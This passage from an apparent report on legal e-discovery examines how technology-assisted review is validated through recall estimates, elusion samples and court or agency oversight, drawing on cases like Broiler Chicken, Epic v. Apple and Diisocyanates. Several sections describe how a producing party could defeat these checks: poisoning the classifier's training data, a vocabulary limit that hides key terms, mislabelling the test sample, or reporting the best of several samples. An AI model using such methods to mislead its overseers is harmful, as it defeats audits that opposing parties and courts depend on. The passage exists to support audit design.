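But he was too confident about what the sample would show. Borrowing from Donald Rumsfeld, he wrote that sampling the null set would turn a "known unknown" into a "known known". In the example above, the parties would know only that between 2,450 and 8,300 documents were missing. His overconfidence did little harm, because the order set no pass mark. Mallinckrodt had to produce any responsive documents in the sample, and the parties would then discuss whether to change the keywords. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* (2018) welcomed the decision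 as an advance in the law on legal search.

The plaintiffs sampled only documents that matched no keyword, so the sample could not catch responsive documents that matched a keyword but that reviewers then rejected. The law firm Sidley describes a later patent case in the same district, over a cooling fan worn around the neck. The special master, Philip Favro, worked out an agreed order with the parties that required the plaintiff to redo part of its production and test for elusion. The null set in that test included documents that matched no search term and also those that reviewers had rejected.

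Losses at each stage compound. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a team that searches with keywords, then with TAR, and then has people read the results. If each stage catches 70% of the responsive documents that reach it, end-to-end recall is 70% × 70% × 70%, or 34%. The team could truthfully report 70% recall for its software while producing only about a third of the responsive documents.

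### Why 70 to 80%?

Gilbert's order also used the customary range of 70 to 80% recall, treating an estimate in that range as consistent with an adequate review. Under the order, a lower or higher estimate did not settle whether a review was adequate.

Grossman and Cormack trace the 70% figure to studies of disagreement among reviewers. When two competent teams label the same documents, each marks as responsive at most about 70% of the documents the other does. Even a careful human review will therefore score about 70% when measured against an independent expert's labels. Lawyers turned this into a minimum standard for all reviews, often without specifying who should label the sample.

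A recall threshold is far easier to meet when the producing party's reviewers assess their own work than when an independent expert does. Suppose a team discards 30% of the documents it considers responsive. Its recall is 70% by its own labels. An independent expert would agree with only about 70% of those labels, which would bring the estimate down to 49%.

Grossman and Cormack propose a more convincing test, which they believed nobody had yet used. Two equally qualified, independent teams would label the sample. One team's labels would serve as the standard, and the review would pass if it matched those labels at least as well as the other team did. This would cost more, but it would compare the review directly with competent human work instead of using an arbitrary percentage.

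The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023), a template that parties can adapt, sets a provisional threshold of 75% recall and defends it on different grounds. The first is that competent users of the technology can reach it. In a series of public tests from 2008 to 2010, seven of 53 submissions reached 75% recall. In 2015, 21 of 34 did so with precision of at least 50%, counting each participant's best attempt on each collection. This shows that 75% was realistic for the tools of the time. If newer tools do better, the same argument would support a higher threshold.

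The protocol also argues that documents repeat one another. A decision to raise prices may appear in an email, several replies and the minutes of a meeting, so a search that misses a quarter of the documents may miss much less than a quarter of the information. This is often true of routine business, but the argument is weaker when someone has tried to keep a discussion out of writing and only one message records it. The protocol acknowledges that an average can also hide a whole topic that the search missed.

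The cost of searching further also limits how much recall a requesting party can demand. Larry Lawson, the former chief executive of Spirit AeroSystems, sued the company in Kansas over a retirement agreement and insisted on an extensive TAR review of its files. *Court Grants Motion of Defendant to Shift Disproportionate TAR Costs to Plaintiff* (eDiscovery Today, 2020) reports that the court had warned him he would have to pay if he did not narrow his requests. In *Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems, Inc*, Mitchell (2020) ordered him to pay.

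In a later order in *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas explained that Lawson had persisted with the review after it became disproportionate to the needs of the case. Sidley puts the total award at about $850,000, including the cost of arguing over the expenses. The decision gives requesting parties a strong reason to accept a reasonable result, since they may have to pay to search for the remaining documents.

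### The 2023 model protocol

The Future Society and IEEE propose a compromise in which the producing party need not disclose its training documents but must name its review methods and the people accountable for them, and must test the results. The requesting party may suggest up to 500 documents as training examples. The producing party need not use them but must say whether it did.

The protocol and a model that Grossman and Cormack published both draw on the *Broiler Chicken* order. The table compares their main terms for a review that uses TAR.

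| | Gilbert | Grossman and Cormack | The Future Society and IEEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of documents marked responsive | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Sample of documents left out of the production | 500 that reviewers rejected and 2,000 that software excluded | 400 that reviewers rejected and 1,600 that software excluded | 3,400 from both groups together |
| Test of keyword exclusions | None in the recall estimate | 1,600 more documents, included in the recall estimate | Separate test with samples of 400 and 6,000 |
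| Guide to adequate recall | 70–80% | 70–80% | 75% |

All three use blind review. The Future Society and IEEE use a single sample of 3,400, which makes it harder to tell whether the software or the reviewers caused a low score, but their separate keyword test fills an important gap in the *Broiler Chicken* order. Search terms pass the numerical part of that test if they exclude no more than one responsive document for every ten they keep. A party that only just met both this limit and the 75% threshold for the review would have an end-to-end recall of 68%.

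The sample size should change with the share of responsive documents, according to calculations made for the protocol. In a hypothetical collection of two million documents, if at least 10% are responsive, a null-set sample of 2,230 keeps the margin of error for recall within five percentage points. If fewer than 1% are responsive, a sample of 12,050 keeps the margin within ten points in only half of the outcomes considered. The default of 3,400 is meant for collections in which 5 to 7% of the documents are responsive, or for parties who do not know the share.

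Despite these calculations, the protocol requires the producing party to report recall only as a single estimate. A review with an estimate of 76% would meet the threshold even if its true recall could easily be 66%. The authors argue that once recall is in an acceptable range, lawyers learn more from reading the missed documents than from refining the estimate. This is reasonable when the margin of error is small, a condition they specify. The producing party must also disclose the six numbers used to calculate the estimate, so its opponent can calculate the margin.

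Lawyers therefore have to read every responsive document in the null-set sample and ask whether it is important and adds anything to the production. If one document meets both conditions, the review may need more work even if recall is above 75%. In a null set of 950,000, each document in a sample of 3,400 represents about 280 documents, so if the sample contains one important document, there may be many more in the null set. But the sample has only about a one in 280 chance of including any particular document, so it will almost certainly miss a single email in the null set that would decide the case.

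A dishonest party could also draw several samples and report only the best result. The protocol describes a simple defence, which is to give the opponent a list of the sampled documents' identification numbers before anyone reads them. Its standard terms omit this step on the assumption that most lawyers behave ethically. Including it would take almost no effort, and without it the requesting party has to trust that its opponent drew only one sample.

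## How did tests of the finished production mislead?

Two large antitrust cases show how test figures can make a production look better than it is. United Airlines reported a precision of 58%, but only about one in six of the documents it sent its opponents was responsive. Apple's opponents argued that it could pass a 75% recall target while missing more than 40% of the responsive documents outside one huge batch of near-identical emails. In both cases the opponents noticed the problem because the evidence was in the production. They could not have found missing documents by reading what they received, and a correctly calculated average can hide such omissions.

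### United's 3.5 million documents

In *Domestic Airline Travel*, passengers accused major US airlines of limiting seats on domestic flights and charging high fares. The parties had agreed on a minimum recall of 75%. Guha and colleagues write that United reported 85% recall and 58% precision, based on its control set. United then produced 3.5 million documents, of which only 600,000 were responsive, according to eDiscovery Daily Blog's *Plaintiffs Granted Discovery Extension Due to Defendant’s TAR Review Glitch*. United's own sample implied 97.4% recall and 16.7% precision.

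At 58% precision, 600,000 responsive documents would have come with about 430,000 irrelevant ones, but the passengers received 2.9 million irrelevant ones. They caught the problem themselves when they found that only a small percentage of the documents was usable, according to Law360's *In re* page on the case. In September 2018, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly gave them six more months to gather evidence, over the defendants' objections. She did not rule on United's argument that precision below 17% was reasonable, because she had to decide only whether the passengers could have expected so much irrelevant material.

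United met the recall target on either set of figures, so a test of recall alone would not have revealed the error. The passengers noticed it because they had to read the irrelevant documents. If the software had instead rejected responsive documents, the passengers would have received a smaller production and had less reason to complain.

Guha and colleagues compare the case to a modern "document dump", in which lawyers label barely relevant documents as responsive. The software then returns more documents like them, and recall looks high while the important documents stay hidden. The comparison is loose, because low precision does not show that United's lawyers mislabelled anything on purpose. The high recall also suggests that most of the responsive documents were in the production.

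### 2.2 million versions of one email

The dispute in *Epic v. Apple* concerned how to calculate recall. In December 2020 the plaintiffs told the court that 2.2 million of the 3.8 million documents Apple had produced were versions of a single automatically generated email. They argued that counting these emails could raise Apple's overall recall above 75% even if its recall for all other documents was 57%.

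The table shows how this could happen, assuming that every document Apple produced was responsive and that Apple found every version of the email.

| | Found | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emails | 2.2 million | 0 | 100% |
| All other responsive documents | 1.6 million | 1.2 million | 57% |
| Total | 3.8 million | 1.2 million | 76% |

The 57% was the plaintiffs' example of what the calculation would allow, and nobody had measured it. But the arithmetic is sound, and Apple could have benefited from the calculation without misstating any numbers.

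The parties had foreseen the problem and agreed, in their agreement on electronic documents, to exclude any set of duplicates or automatically generated documents from the recall calculation if it made up more than 2% of the total. The automatic emails made up 58% of what Apple had produced, but the dispute still went before a judge.

Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson, who would decide *FTC v. Uber* in 2026, gave the parties guidance at a hearing on December 9 and told them to negotiate again. They filed an agreed validation protocol on December 14, and he signed it the next day. The dispute took less than two weeks to resolve, largely because the plaintiffs could count the emails in the production and explain exactly what was wrong with the proposed calculation.

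### What an average can hide

An opponent has much less evidence of a problem when the software is bad at finding one type of document. Guha and colleagues imagine a case with 1,000 responsive documents: 800 technical reports and 200 emails. The software finds 700 of the reports and 50 of the emails. Overall recall is 75%, within the range lawyers usually accept, but recall is 87.5% for reports and only 25% for emails.

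Such a gap is plausible because emails are short and full of abbreviations and spelling mistakes. It could also matter a lot, since people often write things in emails that they would leave out of a report. Yet a producing party that reported only the 75% would be telling the truth. Guha and colleagues think courts could not punish it for giving only an average unless it deliberately misrepresented the search.

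This is one of six weaknesses in TAR that Guha and colleagues identify. They illustrate them with a patent dispute between two chip companies, Qualcomm and Broadcom, in which neither side used TAR. The case depended partly on whether Qualcomm had taken part in an industry group called the Joint Video Team, which Qualcomm denied. At trial, Broadcom revealed that Qualcomm had failed to produce 21 emails sent to one of its employees from the group's mailing list. Later searches turned up thousands more relevant documents. Guha and colleagues ask how TAR might have hidden those 21 emails.

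A biased seed set could teach the software to reject emails from the JVT. If lawyers use emails from other mailing lists as examples of non-responsive documents, the software may learn to reject mailing-list emails in general.

Someone could also tamper with the documents. An employee who expected a lawsuit could save thousands of draft emails that mention the JVT list beside irrelevant text. Software trained on those drafts would learn to associate the list with irrelevance, an attack called data poisoning. Changes to a single document can also hide it from already-trained software. A few misspellings may be enough, and poor scanning software can introduce them by accident, such as by reading "JVT" as "IUT".

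Combining several requests in one model creates another weakness. Suppose Broadcom requests documents on two subjects, and there are 100,000 about patent filings and 21 about the JVT. The JVT emails make up only 0.02% of the responsive documents, so the software could miss all of them and still appear to work well. Researchers call this hidden stratification and have found it in software that reads chest X-rays. The software often failed on images with no chest drain visible, possibly because it had learned to detect the drain as well as signs of disease.

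The evidence that this happens in document review is weaker. In a 2015 simulation, Cormack and Grossman found that continuous active learning reached high recall on every part of a multi-part topic. Guha and colleagues acknowledge this result but want tests on more kinds of collections and software before anyone dismisses the risk.

The choice of when to stop training can also leave documents hidden, as Guha and colleagues illustrated with a small simulation. They mixed two relevant documents about the JVT with 1,329 irrelevant emails. Some of these emails discussed a video format the JVT had developed, which made the task mildly difficult. The software started with one relevant document, an email chain, and had to find the other, a set of meeting notes. In each round it chose one more document and received the correct label. Until about the 400th round, it classified the notes as irrelevant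 with high confidence.

A team that stopped after 300 rounds would have missed half of the relevant documents. Validation might not have helped, because a random sample of 100 of the remaining documents would have had only about a 10% chance of including the notes. But the simulation is weak evidence about real cases because it used a very simple model, as Guha and colleagues point out, and because a search for one remaining document is an extreme test. The software did better, though not impressively, than someone reading the collection in random order, who would have needed about 665 documents on average to find the notes.

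The sixth weakness favours companies that are often in court, because they can use labelled documents from earlier cases to learn where each tool fails. A company might discover that one setting works well on long documents but misses short messages, then choose that setting when the damaging evidence is likely to be in short messages. Its opponent would have no comparable collection to help it find the flaw.

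Guha and colleagues describe what could happen but admit they lack data on how often it does. They conclude that abuse is possible but preventable. Several of the tricks require deliberate tampering, which courts can already punish, and many would hide only some of the evidence. An opponent may find what was hidden by questioning witnesses or searching further, as Broadcom did, although that possibility is less reassuring when nothing else points to the missing documents.

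### When the producing party marks its own test

Every recall figure depends on labels, which the producing party's lawyers usually supply. Guha and colleagues warn that these lawyers could mislabel the test sample and report misleading results. A few wrong labels would be enough. In the worked example of the *Broiler Chicken* test, ten responsive documents in the sample of excluded documents represented 4,500 missed documents. Marking five of the ten as non-responsive would have raised estimated recall from 85% to 89%, and marking all ten that way would have raised it to 94%.

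Even an honest lawyer can overstate recall. Many documents are borderline, and the search is more likely to have rejected these than clearly relevant ones, so a lawyer who reads the request narrowly will usually report a higher recall. The blind review in the *Broiler Chicken* order does not correct for this.

Counting privileged documents as found can also inflate the producing party's recall figure, because the opponent will never receive them.

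An opponent can check the labels only by reading documents marked non-responsive, the ones producing parties are most reluctant to share. The US Department of Justice asks for this access in antitrust matters, and its model agreements let its staff review non-responsive documents from the validation sample. A private litigant has less bargaining power than a department that can challenge a merger, so it may have to accept its opponent's labels or persuade a judge to intervene.

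### Can better figures replace a look inside?

Guha and colleagues recommend that producing parties report recall separately for different kinds of documents. In their example, Broadcom would then see that the search had found only a quarter of the responsive emails. When nobody knows in advance which groups matter, software can sort similar documents into clusters, and the party can report recall for each. A recall of 76% in one cluster and 35% in another would show that the search was uneven.

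This would have exposed the problem in *Epic v. Apple*, but it can require a lot of reading. To estimate recall for emails within ten percentage points at 95% confidence, lawyers need a sample with about 96 responsive emails. If one email in 200 is responsive, they would have to read about 19,000 emails to find them, then repeat the process for every other group. Guha and colleagues accept that the method may be impractical when responsive documents are rare. The parties would also have to choose the groups before seeing the results, so that the producing party couldn't pick the ones that made its search look best.

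Error analysis costs less. Lawyers read the responsive documents the software missed in the validation sample and look for what those documents have in common. If eight of ten missed documents are short messages, the software probably handles short messages poorly. Ten documents are too few for a reliable percentage, but lawyers can use them to decide where to search next.

Guha and colleagues also propose shared benchmarks, collections of documents with known labels that anyone could use to compare tools. The most realistic they could find came from public tests between 2008 and 2010, which paired invented complaints with documents from tobacco litigation. They want newer benchmarks drawn from real cases and updated often. The government, which already tests face-recognition software this way, could possibly run them. Benchmarks would reduce the advantage of companies with private collections.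 But a tool that does well on a benchmark can still fail in a particular case if the lawyers train it with bad labels.

Guha and colleagues prefer these measures to what they call process transparency, such as requiring a party to share its non-responsive seed documents. Their main reason is cost. Like Peck in *Rio Tinto*, they worry that parties will avoid TAR if using it means long negotiations. They cite defence lawyers who complain of "heavily negotiated, fear-based protocols", though those lawyers' clients also benefit from disclosing less. They also argue that negotiating over the seed set lets both sides manipulate it. A requesting party, for example, could insist on examples that make the software return far too many documents.

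Guha and colleagues' case for relying on figures is conditional. They write that sharing non-responsive seed documents is probably unnecessary if the parties use proper metrics and robust algorithms. A requesting party can't tell from an overall recall figure whether an algorithm is robust, so it would need either some information about the process or a lot of trust. Guha and colleagues seem to recognise this, because they also want producing parties to disclose more about how they prepare documents for the software and which words it can recognise.

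Their example is a vocabulary limit. To save computing effort, engineers often limit software to the most common words in a collection, perhaps 20,000. If "JVT" is not on the list, the software treats it as an unknown word and can't distinguish the JVT mailing list from any other. The emails look normal and the limit is a reasonable design choice, so a judge would struggle to tell an innocent setting from a deliberate one.

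Suppose the software then rejects all 21 emails, leaving them among 900,000 others. A random sample of 2,000 would have less than a 5% chance of including any of them. Reporting recall by document type would not help, because the sample would almost certainly contain none of them. Yet Broadcom, whose defence depended on the JVT, could have found the fault by asking whether the software recognised the term.

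That question helps only an opponent who already knows which word to ask about. If the software misses three-quarters of responsive emails, a random sample can reveal this even if nobody has guessed the cause. Guha and colleagues suggest giving an independent expert, perhaps a special master, access to both the system and the data under a duty of confidentiality. The expert could check the word list and read the rejected documents without the producing party having to show either to its opponent.

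## When did courts and regulators examine the process after all?

Judges examined how a party had searched for documents when the requesting party could show that something had gone wrong, or when the producing party had broken an agreement about its search method. Even then, they seldom examined the training documents themselves. More often they read a description of the training in private, criticised the plan for testing the search, or let the requesting party see some of the rejected documents. The US antitrust agencies ask for much more, and companies that want to complete a merger have good reason to comply.

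### A private look at New York's training

Three African-American residents sued New York City over a policy that reserves half the apartments in certain affordable-housing lotteries for people who already live in the district, arguing that it perpetuates segregation. Parker (2017), the magistrate judge, describes the search for documents in *Winfield et al v. City of New York*. City employees began by reading the files one by one. When the plaintiffs complained about the pace, Parker told the city to use technology-assisted review (TAR). By late 2017 the city had reviewed more than 100,000 documents at a cost of over $350,000.

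The plaintiffs suspected that the city's reviewers were reading their requests too narrowly and had trained the software to do the same. They had evidence only because the city mistakenly left the original text readable when it replaced some supposedly non-responsive documents with placeholder pages. The plaintiffs found five of these documents that looked responsive. The city conceded that the first two were "arguably responsive" and said it had used both to train the software.

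More evidence came from a dispute about privilege. Parker made the city justify withholding a sample of 80 documents. The city dropped its privilege claims on many of them and produced 36, but it relabelled another 15 as non-responsive and still withheld them. Parker read the 15 and found nearly all of them at least somewhat responsive, though most were only marginally relevant. The software was not to blame, because the original reviewers had labelled the documents correctly and the city changed the labels only after it dropped its privilege claims.

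Parker also ordered the city to send her an account, which the plaintiffs did not see, of how it had trained its reviewers and its software. The seed set contained more than 7,200 documents, some chosen at random and others picked as examples, including the plaintiffs' own requests. The city had run five full rounds of training and then a validation test. Parker concluded that the city had trained and used the software appropriately.

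She gave two reasons for discounting the mislabelled documents. One was that a few errors were unlikely to affect software trained on more than 7,000 examples, which is plausible. The other was that the errors were few compared with the 100,000 documents the city had reviewed. That comparison is misleading, because nobody had checked all 100,000 for errors. The plaintiffs had seen only the few documents that the city exposed by accident, and could not tell from those how many of the rest were mislabelled.

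Parker then ordered a sample that could reveal wrongly rejected documents. The city had to show the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts 300 randomly chosen non-responsive documents from its housing agency and the Mayor's Office. After a further search using the plaintiffs' keywords, it had to show them another 100 from the planning department and the head of social services. If reviewers or software had wrongly rejected 1% of the documents from which the 300 were drawn, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

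The plaintiffs had asked for more targeted samples, drawn from documents that the software had ranked just below the cut-off and documents ranked above it that reviewers had rejected. An overly narrow reading of the requests would probably be easiest to see in those documents, whereas a random sample consists mostly of clearly irrelevant files. But only a random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate. Parker refused to make the city reveal its cut-off, and she treated its account of the training as protected work product.

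She said a party would need good cause to investigate an opponent's review process, such as gross negligence, a failure to produce specific documents that probably exist, or other malfeasance. She found no gross negligence by the city, and the plaintiffs' evidence was too weak for her to give them access to the training. But she thought a handful of mistakes, the size of the collection and the low share of responsive documents justified giving them a sample of the documents the city had rejected.

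Private inspection by a judge is inexpensive and keeps a lawyer's strategy hidden from the other side. But the judge reads only what the producing party chose to write, and no one is there to dispute it. A judge would be unlikely to notice a design choice like the 20,000-word vocabulary limit that Guha and colleagues describe, though an opponent's expert might know to ask about it.

Gaps in document productions also led to questions about search methods in *Santa Fe Tobacco* (2018) and *Broiler Chicken Grower II* (2022). The Sedona Conference reports that in *Mercedes-Benz* (2020), a special master refused to make the carmaker use technology-assisted review but said the plaintiffs could ask again if the production turned out to be deficient.

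### Teva's late disclosure

A requesting party may not need to find a fault in the production if its opponent has broken a promise. In *In re Valsartan, Losartan, and Irbesartan Products Liability Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Joel Schneider (2020) had to decide how to treat a drug company that had told its opponents too late that it was using TAR. The plaintiffs accused several manufacturers of selling blood pressure pills contaminated with cancer-causing chemicals. They had filed about 670 personal injury complaints, and Schneider thought as much as a billion dollars might be at stake.

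In June 2019 the parties agreed on a protocol, which the court adopted as an order. It required them to discuss TAR "as early as possible" and to cooperate on any TAR method before using it to narrow the documents for review. They then spent a year negotiating keywords. Teva, one of the manufacturers, refused to test how many documents the proposed keywords would match. After agreeing to the keywords, Teva complained that they matched too many documents. The plaintiffs accepted a narrower list in June 2020.

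A week later, Teva told the plaintiffs it would use software that learned continuously from its reviewers' decisions. Teva might leave unread any documents the software ranked as unlikely to be responsive. The plaintiffs replied that they would never have accepted the narrower keywords if they had known the documents would have to pass a second filter.

With the court's help, the two sides almost agreed on a TAR protocol that summer, but Teva objected to making the protocol a court order and to letting the plaintiffs read 5,000 documents that the software had rejected. Teva then withdrew its request to use TAR to exclude documents and said that people would review everything.

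Teva then tested the software without telling the plaintiffs. Its lawyers read 15,000 random documents the software had predicted to be non-responsive and found 109 responsive ones, an elusion rate of 0.73%. Teva said nearly all 109 were duplicates or barely relevant. Teva asked Schneider to excuse it from reading any more of the documents the software had ranked low, including about 260,000 from the employees whose files mattered most.

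The sample was more than six times the usual 2,401. At the rate Teva found, those 260,000 documents would have contained about 1,900 responsive ones. Schneider's opinion does not give the number of responsive documents Teva had already found, so Teva's recall is unknown. The test also left out everything that the narrower keywords had removed.

Maura Grossman, the special master in *Broiler Chicken*, had given expert evidence for Teva. Schneider was willing to assume, without deciding, that the software worked, and he accepted that Teva had not acted in bad faith. But he ruled that the court's order took priority over Teva's complaints about the cost of reading everything. Teva was consulting TAR specialists by November 2019 and should have foreseen then that it might use the technology.

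He also declined to rely on Teva's test, because to evaluate it fairly the plaintiffs would have had to investigate how Teva had carried it out, and he thought that would waste time. A test that the producing party designs and runs alone may be sound, but the other side has to trust it or start a new dispute about it.

Schneider let Teva use TAR under the protocol the parties had nearly agreed on, including both terms Teva had rejected. The plaintiffs could therefore choose 5,000 documents that the software had excluded and read any that weren't privileged. This was milder than the outcome of *Progressive v. Delaney*, where the insurer had to hand over every non-privileged document that matched the agreed keywords.

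An opponent who can choose which rejected documents to inspect may find evidence that a random sample would miss. If the 21 Qualcomm emails were among 900,000 rejected documents, a random sample of 5,000 would have about an 11% chance of including any of them. An opponent who could pick out messages from the mailing list might find all 21. But hand-picked documents can't give a fair estimate of elusion, and an opponent needs some information about the rejected files, such as senders and dates, to choose well.

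Teva argued that the plaintiffs had given no reason to suspect its software. A similar argument had succeeded in *Kaye*, but Schneider pointed out that the judge in that case was not applying a court-ordered protocol. Schneider expressly left open how he would have ruled without one.

A broken agreement had a different consequence in *Youngevity v. Smith* (2017). The Sedona Conference recounts that the plaintiffs promised to report how many documents each keyword matched, then refused. They produced 4.2 million pages of matches without reviewing them and mistakenly left out another 700,000 documents. The court told them either to review the documents and produce them again, or to hand over the missing 700,000 and pay for the defendants, who wanted the evidence, to train the TAR software and run it on everything.

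### A test plan rejected before use

In *Winfield* and *Valsartan*, the judges stepped in after the producing party had used its software. Francis (2021), in *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation*, examined a search plan before most of the review had begun. The plaintiffs accused chemical companies of conspiring to restrict the supply and raise the price of two chemicals used to make polyurethane foam. Five of the companies had together collected more than ten million documents. Both sides accepted TAR but disagreed about which keywords to use to narrow the collection beforehand and how to tell when the search was complete.

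Each side asked the court to approve its own approach. The court appointed James Francis, a retired judge, as special master, and he heard technical presentations from both sides' experts.

The companies planned to filter their files with keywords and estimate from a random sample how many responsive documents remained. They would run continuous active learning until they had found 70% of that number, then check the result by sampling the null set. In Francis's example, reviewers pause after finding 2,100 of an estimated 3,000 responsive documents, but then estimate from the null-set sample that another 1,500 remain. Recall is then only 58%, so the review has to resume.

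That check would catch a poor initial estimate, but Francis found two serious faults in the plan. One was that the companies would measure recall only for documents that had matched the keywords. Grossman, who was an expert for the plaintiffs this time, calculated that a company could report 70% recall when its end-to-end recall was only 49%.

The companies had also ignored information available from their own software. The software puts the most promising documents first, so lawyers can use the last few batches to estimate how many responsive documents the next one will contain and whether they are likely to matter. The lawyers would have reason to stop if they were finding routine invoices, and to keep reading if they were finding important evidence.

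Francis saw another advantage in this method, which lets the requesting party look at the responsive documents from the last batches without seeing any non-responsive ones. That avoids the objection that defeated the plaintiffs in *Biomet*. He accepted that elusion tests and recall figures might be enough for keyword searches or older forms of TAR, but he thought it unreasonable for the companies to have a better tool "in their hands" and not use it. On this view, the duty to make a reasonable inquiry becomes more demanding as the technology improves.

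However, the last batches are only as informative as the software's ranking. If the software has wrongly put every message from one mailing list at the bottom, the last batches may contain nothing important even though those messages are still unread. Lawyers would need to sample the unread documents to have a chance of finding them. Francis's two criticisms therefore complement each other, since one is a reason to take a wider sample and the other is a reason to look more closely at the documents nearest the stopping point.

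Francis was also unimpressed by the companies' keywords. The companies argued that the plaintiffs' terms matched too many documents. Those terms matched 67% to 87% of each company's collection, compared with 29% to 55% for the companies' own terms. But the companies had not tested how many responsive documents their narrower terms would miss. For example, they wanted "in person" to count only in documents that also named a competitor. Francis replied that an employee was at least as likely to write about an in-person meeting "with Joe" as one "with Covestro", one of the companies. The extra documents would also cost less to review than the companies suggested, because the software would rank most irrelevant ones too low for anyone to read.

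Francis nevertheless refused to impose the plaintiffs' plan. The plan resembled the *Broiler Chicken* test, with a blind review of 5,000 documents, but also included a sample of the documents that keywords had removed. He thought it went beyond what the law required, partly because it counted mistakes by human reviewers. He suggested that a court could allow for those mistakes by raising the acceptable recall from 70% to perhaps 72% or 75%.

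This is the weakest part of his reasoning. Nobody can know whether an allowance of two points or 20 is right without measuring the mistakes, which the plaintiffs' test would have done. He also said that by the time lawyers calculate recall, it is too late to correct their reviewers. But a company that discovered a common mistake at that stage could still go back to the affected documents.

Francis had a better argument against the plaintiffs' stopping rule, which would have required each company to continue reviewing documents until no more than 5% to 10% of those in the last two batches were responsive, and none of the responsive ones was new or more than marginally relevant. He called rigid criteria arbitrary because a batch might be full of responsive invoices that nobody needed.

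The companies revised their plan so that it measured recall across both the keyword and TAR stages, and the court told them to proceed. Under the order, which Francis (2022) quotes in *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation*, a company that believed its search was complete had to identify every relevant document from its last two batches and say how many it was withholding as privileged. It also had to disclose its recall rate and all the calculations behind it. If the plaintiffs disagreed that the search was complete, the dispute would go back to Francis.

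Under this order the plaintiffs could see the figures without first finding a gap, which the LinkedIn plaintiffs would have to do in 2026. But they received no seed set and had no say over the training. When they asked the court again to impose their keywords, Francis refused in January 2022 because the court had already let the companies choose. The companies, however, had told the court that the arrangement put on them "all risk associated with using unduly narrow search terms". If the companies' keywords made the search unreasonable, the plaintiffs could ask for a remedy at the end.

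### Good recall and a search that stopped too soon

By October 2022 the companies had reported recall of 74% to 89%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Special Master Recommends that Defendants Ordered to Resume TAR Process* (2022). Grossman called these estimates "overly rosy" because the companies had not used blind samples from each group of documents. The plaintiffs also argued that the companies' keywords had missed important evidence.

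Francis examined examples of the disputed documents. He accepted that the plaintiffs' keywords would have found many more responsive documents, but concluded that the missing ones were "probably not of high value". The companies' keywords had covered the main issues, so he let them stand.

He was less satisfied with when three of the companies, Wanhua, Huntsman and Covestro, had stopped reviewing documents. eDiscovery Today reports that 19%, 18% and 15% of the documents in their final batches were responsive, while The Sedona Conference mentions only two companies, at 19% and 15%. At 19%, reviewers were still finding about one responsive document in every five they read.

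The content of those documents mattered as much as their number. They included customers' complaints about price and supply, communications between competitors, and discussions of supply disruptions. Francis conceded that they were not entirely new and that some looked trivial on their own. But the plaintiffs were trying to prove a conspiracy from circumstantial evidence, and he thought such documents would help them "fill in their mosaic".

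After weighing the cost against the likely benefit, he recommended that the three companies continue until no more than 10% of the documents in their last two batches were responsive. The figure came from the upper end of the range he had considered too rigid a year earlier, but he now used it as a presumption, and either side could argue for a different stopping point because of what the documents contained. The Sedona Conference notes that a further order modified his report two days later.

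Francis would not have reached this conclusion from the recall figures alone, because every company had passed the customary 70%. Recall is an average over the whole search and does not show how much work it would take to find the next responsive document. The last batches show this, as well as what kind of evidence the search is still finding. They are part of the record of how the companies searched, so Francis was using evidence about the process to decide whether the result was good enough.

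In January 2023, however, the district judge, W. Scott Hardy, refused to make the companies produce hundreds of thousands of calendar entries and text messages that had matched no keyword, according to Sidley's *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation*. He found that the plaintiffs had not shown that the companies' search methods were unreasonable or inadequate.

### What antitrust agencies ask for

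Companies planning a large merger in the US must notify the FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. If either agency wants to investigate further, it sends a second request, a long demand for documents and information. The companies generally can't complete the merger until they have complied and a waiting period has ended.

Both agencies publish model second requests, and The Sedona Conference sets out their rules on TAR. Under the FTC's October 2021 version, before a company applies the software, it must explain in writing how it intends to use TAR. It must confirm that subject-matter experts will review the seed set and the training rounds. It must also provide figures for recall, precision and statistical confidence, and let FTC staff read statistically significant samples of the documents the software classed as non-responsive.

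At the end of the review, the company must describe how it chose and validated its seed set, how many documents people reviewed, and how many the software rejected without anyone reading them. It must explain how it checked the software's decisions and handled documents the software could not classify. The FTC also wants every statistical analysis of the production's quality and the names of people who can testify about the search.

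The Justice Department's March 2021 version has the same requirements for expert review of the training, statistics and samples of rejected documents. A company must also describe any software it will use to identify or eliminate documents, including keyword searches and tools that remove duplicates. The wording covers "similar technologies", which probably includes generative AI, although the department wrote it before such tools were common in document review.

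These rules combine a process audit with an output audit. The agency learns who trained the software and how, and its staff can check the labels on rejected documents. A written account of the training is easier to evaluate alongside some of the results. In *Winfield*, Parker had only the account and the plaintiffs had only the sample.

Companies can negotiate some of the terms. In 2017 a senior lawyer at the Antitrust Division said it would not let companies manually check documents for responsiveness after TAR had selected them. Such a ban would stop a company's lawyers from removing damaging documents, but it would also stop them from correcting mistakes in the selection. Lawyers who dealt with the Division in later years told The Sedona Conference that the Division sometimes allowed these checks. The Justice Department has reserved the right to do the same checks when it defends other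 government agencies in court.

### How outsiders gain access

The Sedona Conference finds that courts generally require disclosure about TAR only after a party demonstrates a deficiency, or after misconduct or disregard of a protocol that did not allow for TAR. Whether a party can demonstrate a deficiency depends partly on luck. The *Winfield* plaintiffs could challenge the city's labels because the city had failed to hide the text of a few documents. If the city had produced the placeholder pages correctly, the plaintiffs would have had much less to show Judge Parker, even though the reviewers would have made the same mistakes.

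An agreement is a more reliable route, but the requesting party has to get it before the dispute starts. The plaintiffs in *Valsartan* could hold Teva to a promise it had made a year before it announced its plans for TAR. Producing parties can also benefit from being open early. In *Livingston v. City of Chicago* (2020), the city disclosed which software it would use and how it would test the results. The judge considered that transparent enough and let the city proceed over the plaintiffs' objections.

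Merger reviews add a third route. The agency has leverage because the company wants to finish its deal and delay is expensive, so the agency does not need to find a flaw or point to a broken promise. The FTC had to persuade a judge to order the disclosure of 300 training documents in its lawsuit against Uber, whereas in a merger review it could demand a description of the training, the test results and a sample of the rejected documents from the start.

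## How does auditing an advanced AI system differ from checking a document search?

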